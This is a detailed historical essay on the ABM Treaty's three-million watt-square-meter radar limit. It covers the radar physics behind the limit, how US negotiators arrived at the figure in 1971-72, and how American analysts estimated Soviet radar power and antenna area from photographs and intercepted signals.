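Judging missile-defense potential by the power-aperture product produces false alarms, because some large radars have little value for defense. A long-wavelength array that watches for aircraft over the ocean might have a product of 20 million but track warheads too coarsely to guide an interceptor. A large array for following satellites might face the wrong way for defense or have computers that could not handle an attack. The treaty's exemptions removed some of these false alarms, but they made the rule depend again on the owner's purpose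 for the radar.

Misses are more serious for a rule meant to prevent a nationwide defense. They occur when a small radar can do an important part of the job, either because it has a short wavelength or because it is pointed using data from another radar. Suppose outside information narrows the search in the worked example from one steradian to a hundredth of one. The radar with a product of three million can then detect the same warhead at 2,040 kilometers instead of 645. Without that information, it would need a product of 300 million to reach the same range.

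Early-warning radars could supply that information, and the treaty allowed them at any size on a country's periphery. They could do much of the searching for a nationwide defense, leaving inland radars to track warheads and guide interceptors. The three-million limit applied to those inland radars but was based on their ability to search.

The weakness was smaller in 1972 than the equations suggest, since high power was difficult to produce at short wavelengths. The MSR, at around 10 centimeters, had a higher mean power than any other radar in its frequency band, according to *Missile Site Radar*. As long as much shorter wavelengths were impractical for large radars, a limit on power times area also restricted how well a radar could track. An inland network of small radars would still have needed computers, interceptors and a way to pass targets from one radar to another, and the treaty prohibited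 testing non-ABM radars in that role. The product was a reasonable proxy under those conditions, but the treaty did not mention the state of technology that made it one.

### Other measures the negotiators could have used

The obvious alternative was a limit based on the tracking equation, such as power times area squared divided by wavelength squared. This would have covered small, precise radars that the power-aperture limit missed, but also many radars that could not search for missiles at all. For example, an anti-aircraft radar with 20 kilowatts, a 10-square-meter antenna and a 3-centimeter wavelength has a power-aperture product of 200,000, a fifteenth of the limit. By the tracking measure, it would rank more than three times as high as the 70-centimeter radar with a product of three million. Limits on both quantities would have covered both search and tracking, but would also have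 extended the treaty to ordinary air-defense radars, of which the Soviet Union had a great many.

Frequency would have been a poor basis for a limit because no band was used only for missile defense. The PAR and the MSR worked at very different frequencies, and air-defense and air-traffic radars also used the MSR's band. A ban on particular bands would have prohibited many harmless radars and encouraged designers to move to another frequency. A frequency limit would have been easier to check, though, because a radar's frequency can be measured whenever it transmits.

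A builder can lower a radar's peak power without making it any worse at detecting targets, because detection depends on the total energy in the pulses. A radar that radiates one megawatt for 3 percent of the time can search as well as one that radiates 100 kilowatts for 30 percent of the time. The PAR's engineers considered a transistor transmitter with long pulses of 6 milliseconds, which would have kept the peak power down. They chose vacuum tubes instead, which could produce the same energy in shorter, more powerful pulses. A limit on peak power would have favored the transistor design for no military reason.

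Antenna area would have been the simplest quantity to measure from a photograph, but a limit on area alone would have either covered many weak radars or missed the MSR, which guided Safeguard's interceptors. Each MSR face was only about 12 square meters. A 300-square-meter array with a one-kilowatt transmitter is far larger, but its product of power and area is only 300,000 watt-square meters.

The two governments could also have relied entirely on declared purpose, as they did for radars that tracked satellites or checked compliance, but a radar's purpose can change quickly. In the spring of 1965, planners intended the PAR to be an early-warning radar, and by January 1967 they had made it part of an ABM system. They made that change before the radar was built, but the same change after construction would have made the declared purpose wrong without altering the radar's power or antenna area.

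## How the negotiators settled on three million

The American delegation at first asked for a veto on new large radars, without attaching a number. By late 1971 the American figure was one million watt-square-meters, and the president's instructions of March 1972 kept it there. Exactly when and why three million replaced that figure is harder to establish.

The ABM Treaty came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which the United States and the Soviet Union held alternately in Helsinki and Vienna from November 1969. Gerard Smith, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led the American delegation. Nixon sent it instructions in National Security Decision Memoranda (NSDMs), usually after the Verification Panel, a committee under Kissinger, had heard from the departments. These once-secret papers are good evidence of what Washington wanted but weaker evidence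 of what Moscow wanted, because they record Soviet views only as American officials understood them.

### A veto on new radars

On 20 July 1971 Kissinger sent out NSDM 120, the National Security Council's *Further Instructions for the Strategic Arms Limitations Talks at Helsinki (SALT V)* (1971), which changed the instructions Nixon had given shortly before. Nixon had considered "stringent controls" on new large phased arrays and wanted neither country to build one unless both agreed, but Kissinger did not define "large".

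Nixon attached the condition that the agreement refer explicitly to limits on the Hen Houses, the large Soviet early-warning radars, and to an American right to equivalent ones. Without that right, a veto would have favored the Soviet Union, which already had a series of Hen Houses and could have refused to let the United States catch up.

### The one-million line

The Pentagon defined "large" numerically in a paper that the deputy secretary of defense, David Packard, sent to Kissinger on 6 November 1971. The Office of the Secretary of Defense, which wrote the paper, considered it essential that neither country deploy a phased array above one million watt-square-meters without the other's agreement. The proposal would have exempted radars already operating or under construction, and it dealt with early-warning radars separately. The remaining large arrays, which their owners had not declared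 to be ABM radars, were called "other large phased-array radars", or OLPARs.

A radar with a mean power of 10 kilowatts and an antenna of 100 square meters has a product of exactly one million. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, it would detect a warhead at about 490 kilometers, compared with 645 for a radar of three million. The paper contains no such calculation, and its drafters may have preferred a round number. They argued that large arrays had an inherent capability for missile defense, and that such a radar would "raise suspicions and undermine confidence in an agreement" whatever its purpose, even if nobody ever tested it against missiles. This is a reason for a low limit, but not for choosing one million over half a million or two million.

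In his covering memorandum, Packard told Kissinger that the Joint Chiefs of Staff would accept "consultation" on OLPARs, but that he believed mutual agreement was essential. Under a consultation rule, the Soviet Union would have had to discuss a planned large air-defense radar with Washington but could then have built it over American objections, and the United States would have had the same freedom. Requiring mutual agreement would have given each side a veto, so Moscow could have blocked an American radar that had nothing to do with missile defense.

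The Pentagon's civilians also wanted strict control because of their own plan for defending missile silos. This plan, "hard-site defense," would have placed short-range interceptors and small radars beside the silos. By early 1972, Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, was promoting a version that would eventually have allowed each country a thousand or more of these interceptors. If the Soviet Union had that many, its radars elsewhere would matter much more, because they might help turn a defense of silos into a defense of cities. Laird's office therefore made OLPAR controls one of its four principles for hard-site defense and said it would not support the plan without them.

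Kissinger's staff doubted that the plan was worth the trouble. In *SALT -- Verification Panel Meeting, 9 February*, Odeen and Sonnenfeldt (1972) estimated that hard-site defense would save at most about 100 additional American missiles from a Soviet attack. In return, the Soviet Union could use its own hard-site defense to protect about 12 percent of its population, by cheating in ways the United States could not detect. That figure assumed one defended missile field east of the Urals. If the Soviet Union could defend 150 silos, as Laird's office had earlier proposed, and those silos could be west of the Urals, the defense might cover 45 percent of its urban population.

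### Soviet resistance

When the Vienna session ended in early February 1972, the Soviet delegation had still not accepted any limit on OLPARs. Odeen and Sonnenfeldt told Kissinger that its official statements, including one by Alexander Shchukin, a scientist on the delegation, opposed such controls. Almost all its members' informal remarks did too. The possible exception was a remark by Shchukin, who had implied to Paul Nitze, Laird's representative at the talks, that officials in Moscow would discuss the subject again during the recess.

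Soviet negotiators had been more flexible on declared ABM radars. They had accepted the American idea of confining them to a few small areas, called modern ABM radar complexes, and were hinting at six to eight complexes where the United States had proposed four.

Laird's office was optimistic that the Soviet Union would accept a limit on OLPARs. The Soviet delegation was asking for limits on the radars and interceptors that defended missile fields, so that a country could not use them to build a defense of its whole territory. The office reasoned that a government with that worry could hardly leave all other large radars unrestricted. The argument is good, and the Soviet Union did accept a limit within four months. But the prediction rested on this reasoning and one hint from Shchukin, and Odeen and Sonnenfeldt thought the evidence suggested that the Soviets would keep resisting.

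They also warned Kissinger that the American side was still divided. Smith's delegation was pressing Moscow to let each country veto the other's radars, but the Joint Chiefs would "almost certainly" oppose giving both countries that right, and they had been particularly hostile to any OLPAR controls.

By then the delegation had made a second offer, on 26 January 1972. Nixon's next instructions list it as an alternative to the "mutual agreement" proposal and class both as strict limits, but do not repeat its terms. It may have been an early version of the final numerical ban, since a ban is the obvious alternative to a veto. The veto was still the main American demand two weeks later.

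### The instructions of March 1972

Nixon approved new instructions on 23 March, shortly before the talks resumed in Helsinki. In the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 158*, he told the delegation to continue "for now" to press for strict limits on OLPARs, using either the veto or the January offer.

The one-million figure appears in a different paragraph, on ABM radars at missile fields. The delegation was to begin by seeking the same kind of small radar complexes there as around a capital. It could explore an alternative only if the Soviet Union kept resisting such complexes at missile fields and agreed to include submarine-launched missiles in the accompanying freeze on offensive weapons, which would allow a formal American offer of two ABM sites for each country. The alternative capped the number of radars at a field. It also barred any radar there from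 exceeding 10⁶ watt-square-meters, except the four Safeguard radars that the United States was building at its two sites.

The memorandum's limit of 10⁶ appears online as "106" because the exponent has dropped onto the line, both in the State Department's edition and in the scanned text of the CIA's copy, the National Security Council's *Instructions for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks at Helsinki (SALT VII)* (1972). A limit of 106 would have ruled out even a one-square-meter antenna radiating 107 watts, which would be useless for missile defense. The Pentagon's November paper confirms the intended figure by giving it in words, as "one-million".

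Nixon also used the rule on early-warning radars as leverage. The two delegations had provisionally agreed on its wording, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense had suggested accepting it to win Soviet agreement on OLPARs. In return, the Pentagon had wanted a clear record that early-warning radars must remain vulnerable to missile attack and that neither country would strengthen the anti-aircraft defenses around them. Nixon told the U.S. delegation that it did not need to make any further statement about those defenses, but he withheld final acceptance of the early-warning rule until the two sides had settled the OLPAR question.

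The two rules also depended on each other in practice. Without an OLPAR limit, a government could have built an early-warning radar inland and called it something else.

In the winter, American agencies had argued over how to record the understandings that accompanied the treaty's text. The Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs wanted both delegations to initial them, while others thought a statement at a formal session was enough. In his instructions, Nixon now asked for a public agreed record, initialed by the heads of the delegations or their representatives. The three-million limit later took this form. If it had been only an American statement, it would not have bound the Soviet Union, just as the American criteria for testing "in an ABM mode" did not.

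In November the Pentagon had proposed making those criteria numerical too, counting a test as an ABM test if the target exceeded 2 kilometers per second or rose above 40 kilometers. But Nixon asked the delegation to give the Soviet side "qualitative examples", and the American statement of 7 April contained no speeds or altitudes. The limit on radar size was therefore unusual in staying numerical until the end of the talks.

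Some officials at the Pentagon already expected Nixon to give ground. Gardiner Tucker, the assistant secretary of defense for systems analysis, welcomed the toughness of the opening position on OLPARs in *SALT VII Instructions*, a memorandum that Laird read on 29 March. But he also saw in the instructions "a willingness to fall back", and picked out the words "for now" as a sign of this. He was more upset that Nixon had rejected hard-site defense. That decision also weakened one argument for a very low OLPAR limit, since each country would now have at most 200 interceptors for large radars to support, instead of a thousand or more.

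### From one million to three

On 10 April the U.S. delegation could not yet propose the one-million ceiling for radars at missile fields. *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1972) rejected a Soviet ABM proposal of 6 April and authorized the delegation to offer two sites for each country and to continue negotiating over radar complexes without the size limit.

Forty-six days later, Nixon and Brezhnev signed a treaty that largely followed that alternative. It allowed two large radars at a missile field, as an exception for Safeguard, and up to eighteen others below a fixed size. That size was now three million, and Agreed Statement F used the same figure for OLPARs.

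Much of the bargaining in those weeks took place outside the formal talks. Kissinger discussed SALT on a secret trip to Moscow in April, and he and Smith exchanged private "backchannel" messages during and after it. The State Department's *Kissinger’s Secret Trip to Moscow and Aftermath, April 19–May 17, 1972*, which lists the surviving documents, also includes three more decision memoranda, NSDMs 164, 166 and 167, and two memoranda from Laird, one to Kissinger and one to Nixon.

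The instructions from July 1971 to April 1972 show why the same number ended up in two places. Before three million appeared, American officials were already using one million both as the threshold for OLPARs and as the proposed ceiling for radars at missile fields, and the two figures then tripled together. The instructions do not show who proposed three million, whether Moscow first asked for a higher figure, or what either government received for accepting it.

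### The Missile Site Radar as the anchor

Agreed Statement B assigns the new figure to the MSR by stipulation, so it need not match the radar's actual power-aperture product. The MSR's published antenna size is compatible with three million if the mean power was about 240 kilowatts, counting the area of one face, or 60 kilowatts, counting all four. But the antenna size alone does not establish whether three million was the actual product, a rounded version of it, or a figure the negotiators chose for other reasons.

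In the March instructions, Nixon also wanted to exempt four Safeguard radars from the one-million ceiling, including the MSRs at Grand Forks and Malmstrom. This suggests that American officials believed the MSR exceeded one million, which for a radar of its size means a mean power of more than 81 kilowatts if one face is counted, or 20 kilowatts if all four are counted. The exemption might have been a precaution, or the drafters might have listed all four radars together because the two larger ones needed it. Still, the MSR was probably above one million, and the three-million ceiling matched it exactly.

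Two motives for setting the limit at the MSR's level are plausible, though neither appears in the American instructions. First, a limit defined by the smaller American radar was easier to present as equal treatment. The March formula would have let the United States keep its large radars at missile fields while barring the Soviet Union from building any there above one million. Second, the MSR's role in Safeguard gave the limit a military rationale, whereas the Pentagon's paper had no comparable reference point for one million.

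Agreeing on a number also let both sides avoid an argument about the MSR's secret power. If the delegations had instead banned any phased array "more powerful than the MSR," Soviet designers would have had to estimate the MSR's power to know what they could build, and American officials could have disputed the estimate without revealing the true value. With a written limit of three million, each government could check its own designs by multiplying power by antenna area. Estimating the other side's radars remained difficult, but both governments were comparing them with the same number.

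Raising the ceiling from one million to three million, however, loosened the limit at missile fields. Eighteen radars just below the new ceiling have a combined product of almost 54 million, compared with 18 million at the earlier one. Article III thus allowed a missile field eighteen radars, each almost as powerful as the MSR, though this mattered little after the 1974 protocol.

### What changed when the veto became a ban

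Moving from one million to three million raised the search range of a radar at the limit by only about 32 percent, which gives the defense 22 more seconds in the worked example. More importantly, it allowed either government to build phased arrays between the two figures without the other's consent.

The change from requiring consent to imposing a prohibition had larger effects. The table applies the Pentagon's November 1971 proposal and the final rule to four hypothetical radars, none of which is an ABM, early-warning or instrumentation radar.

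| Radar | Product | Pentagon proposal, 1971 | Agreed Statement F, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small air-defense array | 0.8 million | Allowed | Allowed |
| Larger air-defense array | 2 million | Needs the other side's consent | Allowed |
| Air-traffic array | 5 million | Needs the other side's consent | Prohibited |
| Inland satellite-tracking array | 120 million | Needs the other side's consent | Allowed |

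The final rule, Statement F, is stricter on the air-traffic array than a veto would have been. Under a veto, the owner could have explained the radar and perhaps won approval, but Statement F made no exception for a convincing explanation. The two governments could still have amended the treaty, but amending a treaty is a more serious step than approving one radar.

For a satellite-tracking array, the final rule is much weaker than the Pentagon's proposal. Under the proposal, the Soviet Union could not have started such a radar without asking Washington, and American officials could have demanded information or refused. Under Statement F, it could build the radar and describe its purpose. The Pentagon had wanted consent for large arrays because of what they could do, "whether for new air defense systems or other functions". With the exemptions for space tracking and verification, that principle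 no longer applied to the very largest arrays.

The outcome suited the United States, which did not have to change any of its radar plans to meet the three-million limit. It also suited the Soviet Union in some respects. The Soviet Union kept its Hen House radars, and the treaty did not name them, although Nixon had asked for an explicit reference in July 1971. The United States got its right to equivalent radars indirectly, because the early-warning rule applied to both countries.

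### Objections from the Pentagon

The Joint Chiefs and the Pentagon's civilians had taken opposing positions, and the final rule gave each side part of what it wanted. The Chiefs' main complaint about a Soviet veto no longer applied, because American commanders would never need Moscow's permission to build a radar and would not even have to consult Moscow about radars for satellite tracking. In exchange, the Chiefs accepted an outright ban on large arrays for air defense, which they might one day have wanted.

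The civilians had more reason to be disappointed. They had argued that any new array above one million would damage confidence in the treaty unless both governments approved it, but the rule now allowed unlimited numbers of air-defense radars of up to three million. By their reasoning, a Soviet network of such radars would look suspicious even though each one was permitted. When the State Department explained the rule to Nixon, it did not address radars between one and three million. The short search range of these radars only partly answers the civilians' concern, because an early-warning radar could still give them their targets.

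As Tucker had expected, the United States retreated from its opening position, but the Soviet Union moved further. In February its negotiators were resisting any constraint on OLPARs, and in May they accepted a prohibition with a numerical limit. Accepting a limit three times as high as the Pentagon's was a moderate concession in return. The exemptions based on purpose were a larger concession because they allowed radars of any strength, whereas the higher limit allowed somewhat stronger ones.

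## Estimating the product from satellite images and intercepted signals

The treaty did not require either government to declare the power or antenna area of its radars, so American analysts had to estimate both for Soviet radars, mainly by measuring antennas in satellite photographs and recording the radars' signals. Area was easier to estimate than power. In a memorandum on verifying the power-aperture limit, staff at the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO, 1974), the agency in charge of American spy satellites, advised that collecting enough accurate power measurements would be "difficult, if not impossible". The declassified copy leaves out their reasons.

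This mattered a great deal for small radars but hardly at all for the largest ones, whose antennas were so big that almost any transmitter would bring the product above three million watt-square meters.

### Measuring the antenna face

The area of a rectangular array is its width times its height. The width is clear in a satellite image taken from overhead, but the height is harder to measure because the face leans back only slightly and appears almost edge-on.

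A radar face 80 meters wide and 80 meters tall that leans back 20 degrees from the vertical covers a strip only 27 meters deep when seen from directly overhead, since 80 × sin 20° is about 27. An analyst who knows the angle can divide the depth by its sine to recover the 80 meters, but one who thinks the angle is 25 degrees gets 65 meters. A slanted view from the front reduces the error. From 60 degrees above the horizon, the face appears about 61 meters tall, and the same mistake about the angle makes the estimate only about 5 meters too short. Shadows provide a separate check. The top edge of this face is 75 meters above its foot, so when the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, the edge's shadow falls on level ground 130 meters from the point directly below it.

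American photo-interpreters studied the tilt of the antenna faces. In a report on the radar near Krasnoyarsk, which they called Abalakovo, the CIA compared the radar's tilt with that of other large new Soviet arrays.

Because area is width times height, an analyst who overestimates each side of the 80-meter face by 4 meters, or 5 percent, overestimates the area by about 10 percent. A given error in meters causes a larger percentage error in the area of a smaller antenna. A square antenna of 10 square meters is about 3.2 meters on a side. If the analyst can measure each side only to within half a meter, the area could be anywhere from 7 to 13 square meters. The radar would then reach the treaty's limit of three million watt-square meters at a mean power somewhere between 220 and 420 kilowatts.

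The analyst also has to measure the array, not the building around it. Each face of the MSR covered only about 12 square meters of a much larger structure. The press report *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* described the Krasnoyarsk complex as 479 feet long and 288 feet wide. Using those figures as the antenna's dimensions would give an area of about 12,800 square meters, roughly twice that of the real receiver. Some elements in an array may also be dummies that never transmit, and a photograph of the outside would not normally distinguish them.

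Estimates of one real radar, near Pechora in northern Russia, show how much the figures could vary. The Soviet Union began building this large early-warning radar, of a type its designers called Daryal, in November 1974. CIA's *New Phased-Array Radar at Pechora* (1976) put the antenna at about 340 feet by 260 feet, or 104 meters by 79. CIA's *Construction Activity at Pechora Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR*, evidently written somewhat later, gives the length of the receiving face as 95 meters. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, gives its dimensions as 80 meters by 80. The 1976 dimensions imply an area of 8,200 square meters, and Podvig's 6,400. The CIA may have measured the whole paneled wall, or Podvig may have rounded.

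### When the area is enough

Dividing three million by the antenna area gives the mean power at which a radar reaches the limit.

| Antenna | Area | Mean power at three million |
|---|---|---|
| Daryal receiver, CIA dimensions | 8,200 m² | 365 W |
| Daryal receiver, Podvig's dimensions | 6,400 m² | 470 W |
| Daryal transmitter, 30 × 40 m | 1,200 m² | 2,500 W |
| One MSR face | 12 m² | about 240 kW |
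| Small array | 10 m² | 300 kW |

Estimates of the Daryal receiver's area differ by 28 percent, but this changes the power at which the radar would exceed the treaty limit by only about 100 watts, too little to affect whether it does. Even if only the transmitting antenna's area counts, the radar needs just 2,500 watts, about what an electric kettle uses, to exceed the limit of three million watt-square meters.

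A photograph doesn't prove that a radar radiates even that much, but nobody would put up the Daryal's two enormous buildings for a radar so weak. With 2,500 watts and its 6,400-square-meter receiver, it would detect a warhead at about 980 kilometers under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, which gives 140 seconds of warning. Warheads may reflect more at the Daryal's wavelength of 1.5 to 2 meters. Even if they reflected ten times as much, the range would be only about 1,740 kilometers, which gives about four minutes' warning of an attack from another continent.

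An analyst could therefore settle the question long before the radar was switched on. The CIA had the dimensions of the Pechora antenna by September 1976, and according to Podvig the radar went into operation in 1984. The result had no legal consequence, because Pechora was an exempt early-warning radar.

Photographs cannot show whether a radar with a 10-square-meter antenna exceeds the treaty's limit of three million watt-square meters. A mean power of 100 kilowatts gives a product of one million, and 500 kilowatts gives five million, but the two radars might look identical from orbit. The table also shows why the radars closest in size to the MSR were the hardest to check.

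### Which antenna counts

The Daryal's transmitting and receiving antennas were in separate buildings 0.5 to 1.5 kilometers apart. Agreed Statement F did not specify which antenna to measure.

Because "antenna area" comes right after "mean emitted power", it could be read as the area of the transmitting antenna. Physics gives a better reason to use the receiving antenna, since a radar's ability to search depends on the area that collects the echo. If only the transmitting antenna counted, a designer could evade the limit by making that antenna small and the receiving antenna huge. For example, a radar with a mean power of 50 kilowatts, a 10-square-meter transmitting antenna and a 100-square-meter receiving antenna has a product of 500,000 watt-square meters if the transmitting area is used, but five million if the receiving area is used, and the larger figure matches its search performance.

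The receiving antenna's area is therefore the better measure for a rule meant to limit search ability. A government accusing its rival of a violation should still use the area of the smaller antenna, because a radar that exceeds three million watt-square meters by that measure exceeds it under any interpretation. The Daryal exceeds the limit by that measure at any plausible power.

Separate buildings also made it harder to tell what each one was for. In September 1976 the CIA described the second structure at Pechora, about 2,500 feet from the antenna, as a "control building". In a notice to photo-interpreters the next month, CIA (1976), the agency called it a "radar/control building". In its later report on construction at the site, the agency identified the building as the transmitter.

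A new receiver could also work with an older transmitter. Podvig writes that stations of the Daryal type could work with the antennas of older Hen House radars, and that a pilot receiver at Olenegorsk, in the far northwest, apparently used the neighboring Hen House as its transmitter. However, a table in the same article lists the pilot station as a transmitter. For such a pair, analysts could estimate the area from photographs of the new building, but they would have to get the power from the older radar.

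### Estimating power from a signal

Intercepted signals contain most of what an analyst needs to calculate power. In a 1971 study of Soviet radars, the Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) listed the observable features as frequency, pulse repetition rate, antenna scan, pulse width and effective radiated power. Effective radiated power is the power that a source radiating equally in all directions would need to produce the same signal.

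Suppose an aircraft 300 kilometers from a radar measures 2.27 milliwatts per square meter at the center of the beam. A sphere with a radius of 300 kilometers has an area of 1.13 × 10¹² square meters, so the effective radiated power is about 2.6 billion watts. The transmitter is far less powerful because the antenna concentrates its output by a factor called the gain, which equals 4πA/λ², where A is the antenna's area and λ is the wavelength. A 100-square-meter antenna at a wavelength of 70 centimeters has a gain of about 2,560, so the transmitter puts out about one megawatt during each pulse.

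Multiplying the peak power by the pulse length and the pulse rate then gives the mean power. If each pulse lasts 300 microseconds and the radar sends 100 a second, its mean power is 30 kilowatts and its product is three million. Radar engineers also use this relation in reverse. In an American military standard, *MIL-STD-469B Appendix A*, testers measure a transmitter's average power and convert it to peak power.

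The antenna area appears twice in this calculation, once in the gain and once in the product, and it cancels:

P A = S R² λ² D

Here S is the strength of the signal in watts per square meter, R the distance and D the fraction of time that the radar transmits. In principle, a listener in the right place could calculate the product without a photograph. The result applies only to the transmitting antenna, and it is too low if the listener is off the center of the beam or the antenna works imperfectly. It is also half the true value if the radar has steered its beam 60 degrees to one side, because the face then looks half as wide. Photographs of the antenna are a useful check on the result.

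MITRE (1973), a research contractor, studied a satellite system designed to estimate effective radiated power and found that the system's own power readings had a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.89 decibels, or roughly 10 to 23 percent, depending on the frequency. That accuracy would be ample for telling a product of one million from one of ten million, but a product of 3.3 million exceeds the limit of three million by only 10 percent.

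The atmosphere added to the measurement error. Below one or two gigahertz, disturbances in the upper atmosphere cause signals to fade, and in severe magnetic storms MITRE expected swings of more than half a decibel at least 89 percent of the time. Analysts could reduce this error by averaging many readings or choosing quiet periods. The ground and the curve of the earth also distorted signals from beams within two degrees of the horizon. Both problems affected the big Soviet early-warning radars, which worked well below one gigahertz and, like other long-range search radars, kept their beams low. These difficulties may help explain the NRO's pessimism the following year. Its memorandum referred to getting a "sufficient number" of accurate measurements, which calibrating the satellite could not guarantee.

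### What aircraft measured

Before satellites could measure radar power, the CIA used aircraft. Nance (1968), in *Quality ELINT*, describes the agency's first serious attempt, made in 1958 against a Soviet air-defense radar known in the West as Bar Lock. Estimates based largely on photographs had put the peak power of each of its five transmitters as high as 5 megawatts. A C-119 transport aircraft carrying improvised equipment then flew along the air corridors to Berlin and measured somewhat less than 1 megawatt for each. The equipment had uncontrolled errors, but other sources later confirmed the result.

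The upper end of the photographic estimate was thus at least five times too high. A fivefold error in power would multiply the estimated power-aperture product by five, so a legal radar with a product of one million would appear to violate the treaty with a product of five million.

During the 1960s, engineers improved the technique for frequencies below 1,000 megahertz, where the aircraft's body distorted the reading, by mounting the antenna in a small vehicle towed behind the aircraft. Nance's list of missions includes flights over the Barents Sea against a Hen House radar. Some projects needed more than 40 missions, and crews chose targets partly by whether an aircraft could get near them. This seriously limited the technique's use for checking the treaty, because the radars that Statement F prohibited could be deep inside the Soviet Union.

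Analysts could sometimes use photographs to set an upper limit on a radar's power. A radar cannot radiate more power than its electricity supply delivers, and a cooling plant must remove the energy it wastes as heat. A transmitter that is 30 percent efficient needs a megawatt of electricity to radiate 300 kilowatts. If a site with a 10-square-meter antenna has only 200 kilowatts of generating capacity and no outside supply, its product cannot exceed two million and the radar is legal. A larger supply would not show that the radar was illegal, because computers and heating also use electricity and engineers install spare capacity. Buried cables could make the supply look smaller than it was.

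### Catching Hen House by way of the Moon

For radars deep in the interior, the CIA and the US Navy tried to pick up signals reflected off the Moon. Signals from most radars pass through the upper atmosphere into space, and some hit the Moon. *Moon Bounce Elint*, Eliot's article in the CIA's internal journal, describes how American receivers detected the reflections.

In 1960 a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft photographed a very large antenna near Sary Shagan, the Soviet missile test range. According to Eliot, Western listeners first heard its signal in 1962, when the cloud from a Soviet nuclear explosion reflected it. NRO's *Contribution of POPPY Program* dates the interception to late 1963, but by then the Soviet Union had agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, so Eliot's date is more likely. One of the POPPY signals intelligence satellites picked up the radar about six months after the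 first interception.

A signal reflected from the Moon was more than a million billion times weaker than one received by an aircraft ten miles from the transmitter. The receiving dish had to be about 150 feet across, and few such dishes existed. Scientists had also feared that a rough lunar surface would spread each pulse over 0.0116 seconds, more than fourteen times the length of a Hen House pulse. But the Moon turned out to be fairly smooth at radio wavelengths, and most of the echo came from an area a few miles wide.

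The Moon also had to be in the part of the sky that the radar was searching, close to the radar's horizon, and be visible from the United States at the same time. Because the Sary Shagan radar covered a sector of only 31.9 degrees, the dish at Palo Alto, California, could receive its signals for at most 18 hours a month. The Navy made the first interception by way of the Moon in January 1964 from its dish on the Chesapeake Bay, and the CIA's project at Palo Alto followed in August 1965.

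The listeners recorded pulses 800 microseconds long. They found that the radar could spread its signal over a wider band of frequencies to improve its range or its measurement of speed. It could also pause its scan on a target and then move on, which implied computer control. Sometimes it followed the Moon for up to half an hour, apparently for practice, which gave the Americans a continuous signal.

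Eliot also reported a peak power of about 25 megawatts, qualified it with "if correct", and did not explain how analysts had calculated it. Reflections from different parts of the lunar surface could reinforce or cancel each other, so the strength of any one pulse was a poor guide to peak power. Analysts may also have used other interceptions.

The estimate is rough, but it is enough to apply the three-million test. At 25 megawatts, a pulse of 800 microseconds carries 20,000 joules. If each of the radar's faces measured 200 by 20 meters, the size Podvig gives for the deployed Hen Houses, its area was 4,000 square meters and it would reach the limit at a mean power of 750 watts, or about one pulse every 27 seconds. A caption in Eliot's article gives the spacing between three consecutive pulses as 20 seconds, which seems far too slow for a scanning radar and may be a misprint for milliseconds.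 For faces of that size, the product is four million with a spacing of 20 seconds and four billion with 20 milliseconds, both above the limit.

Satellites eventually gave better access. In November 1966 American intelligence officials said they urgently needed to intercept the signals of Soviet ABM radars from orbit. The NRO modified a mission to cover frequencies from 150 to 3,200 megahertz and changed the controls so operators could collect signals on every orbit over the Soviet Union.

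### What outsiders found at Krasnoyarsk

By the 1980s, people outside government were also trying to assess Soviet radars. Most focused on the one near Krasnoyarsk, which Podvig identifies as a later version of the Daryal.

Newspapers gave inconsistent figures for the radar's size. *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, in the Los Angeles Times, described it as ten stories high, while the report that gave the dimensions of the complex described an antenna 22 stories tall. The taller figure fits an 80-meter receiver, and the shorter one may refer to the transmitter. Either size would have been enough to put the radar's power-aperture product over three million watt-square meters.

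In April 1987 *Jane's Defence Weekly* printed a satellite photograph of the site, issued by Space Media Network, a commercial Swedish organization. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987), it appeared to confirm the American charge that the radar broke the treaty. A photograph could confirm the radar's location, and even a coarse one could establish its size. If each side of a square face measures 80 meters, give or take 10, the area is still at least 4,900 square meters, and the radar reaches the limit at little more than 600 watts.

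That September, three members of Congress, four staff members and two outside scientists returned from a visit to the site. They spent four hours there and were the first Westerners to see it from the ground, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987). They went through several floors of the receiver building and two floors of the transmitter building, took about 1,000 photographs and brought back samples of the concrete.

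Their reported findings gave no new figure for the power-aperture product. The radar was unfinished, so there was no transmitter output to measure. They thought the construction was shoddy and saw no sign of protection against nuclear explosions. They concluded that the radar was unlikely ever to be usable for missile defense. A State Department spokesman replied that nothing in the available information changed the government's view that the radar was a violation.

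The visitors had better evidence about timing than earlier accounts did. The *Los Angeles Times* article on the site as an arms-control symbol had given 1987 as the expected operational date, but the visitors estimated that completion was at least two years away. Close inspection could correct an estimate of readiness that satellite photographs had left uncertain. The visitors did not disagree with the government about size.

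### What images could not check

Analysts could easily watch a large radar once they knew where it was, but they had to search the whole Soviet Union to find it. American satellites first detected the Krasnoyarsk radar in July 1983, according to the Los Angeles Times, when it had already been under construction for several years. At Pechora, photo interpreters reported a new radar almost two years after work had begun.

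Images also could not show when the equipment inside a radar was ready. American interpreters had known about construction at the Dog House radar near Moscow for five years by September 1967. That month the CIA (1967) judged its northwest-facing antennas "probably externally complete", but could not tell from that when they would begin to work. Estimates of Soviet radars were still changing at the end of the Cold War. In October 1991 the CIA issued a report on Flat Twin, a Soviet ABM radar, subtitled "Not as Capable as Previously Believed".

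Photographs could give only an upper limit on mean emitted power, so they could not settle whether a small array complied with Statement F. According to a declassified study released by the NRO, limits on technical characteristics are usually harder to verify than limits on numbers. For example, counting ABM complexes is easier than checking whether a country has given its air defenses an ABM capability. The three-million limit was of the harder kind because it applied to a radar's power-aperture product, not to the number of radars.

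Photographs could not show whether a country had tested a radar "in an ABM mode" either, but intercepted signals sometimes could. The Americans knew that the Hen House was tracking the Moon because they received its beam without interruption. But a radar tracking a missile would point its beam at the missile, so a listener elsewhere would pick up only the weak energy that leaked to the side.

Some of the exemptions depended on a radar's purpose, which was the hardest thing to establish from outside. Eliot had unusually detailed information about the Hen House and concluded that it was "a new, sophisticated ABM radar". Podvig, however, describes the versions that the Soviet Union deployed as space-surveillance and early-warning radars, although the first two early-warning radars probably served mainly to alert Moscow's missile defense.

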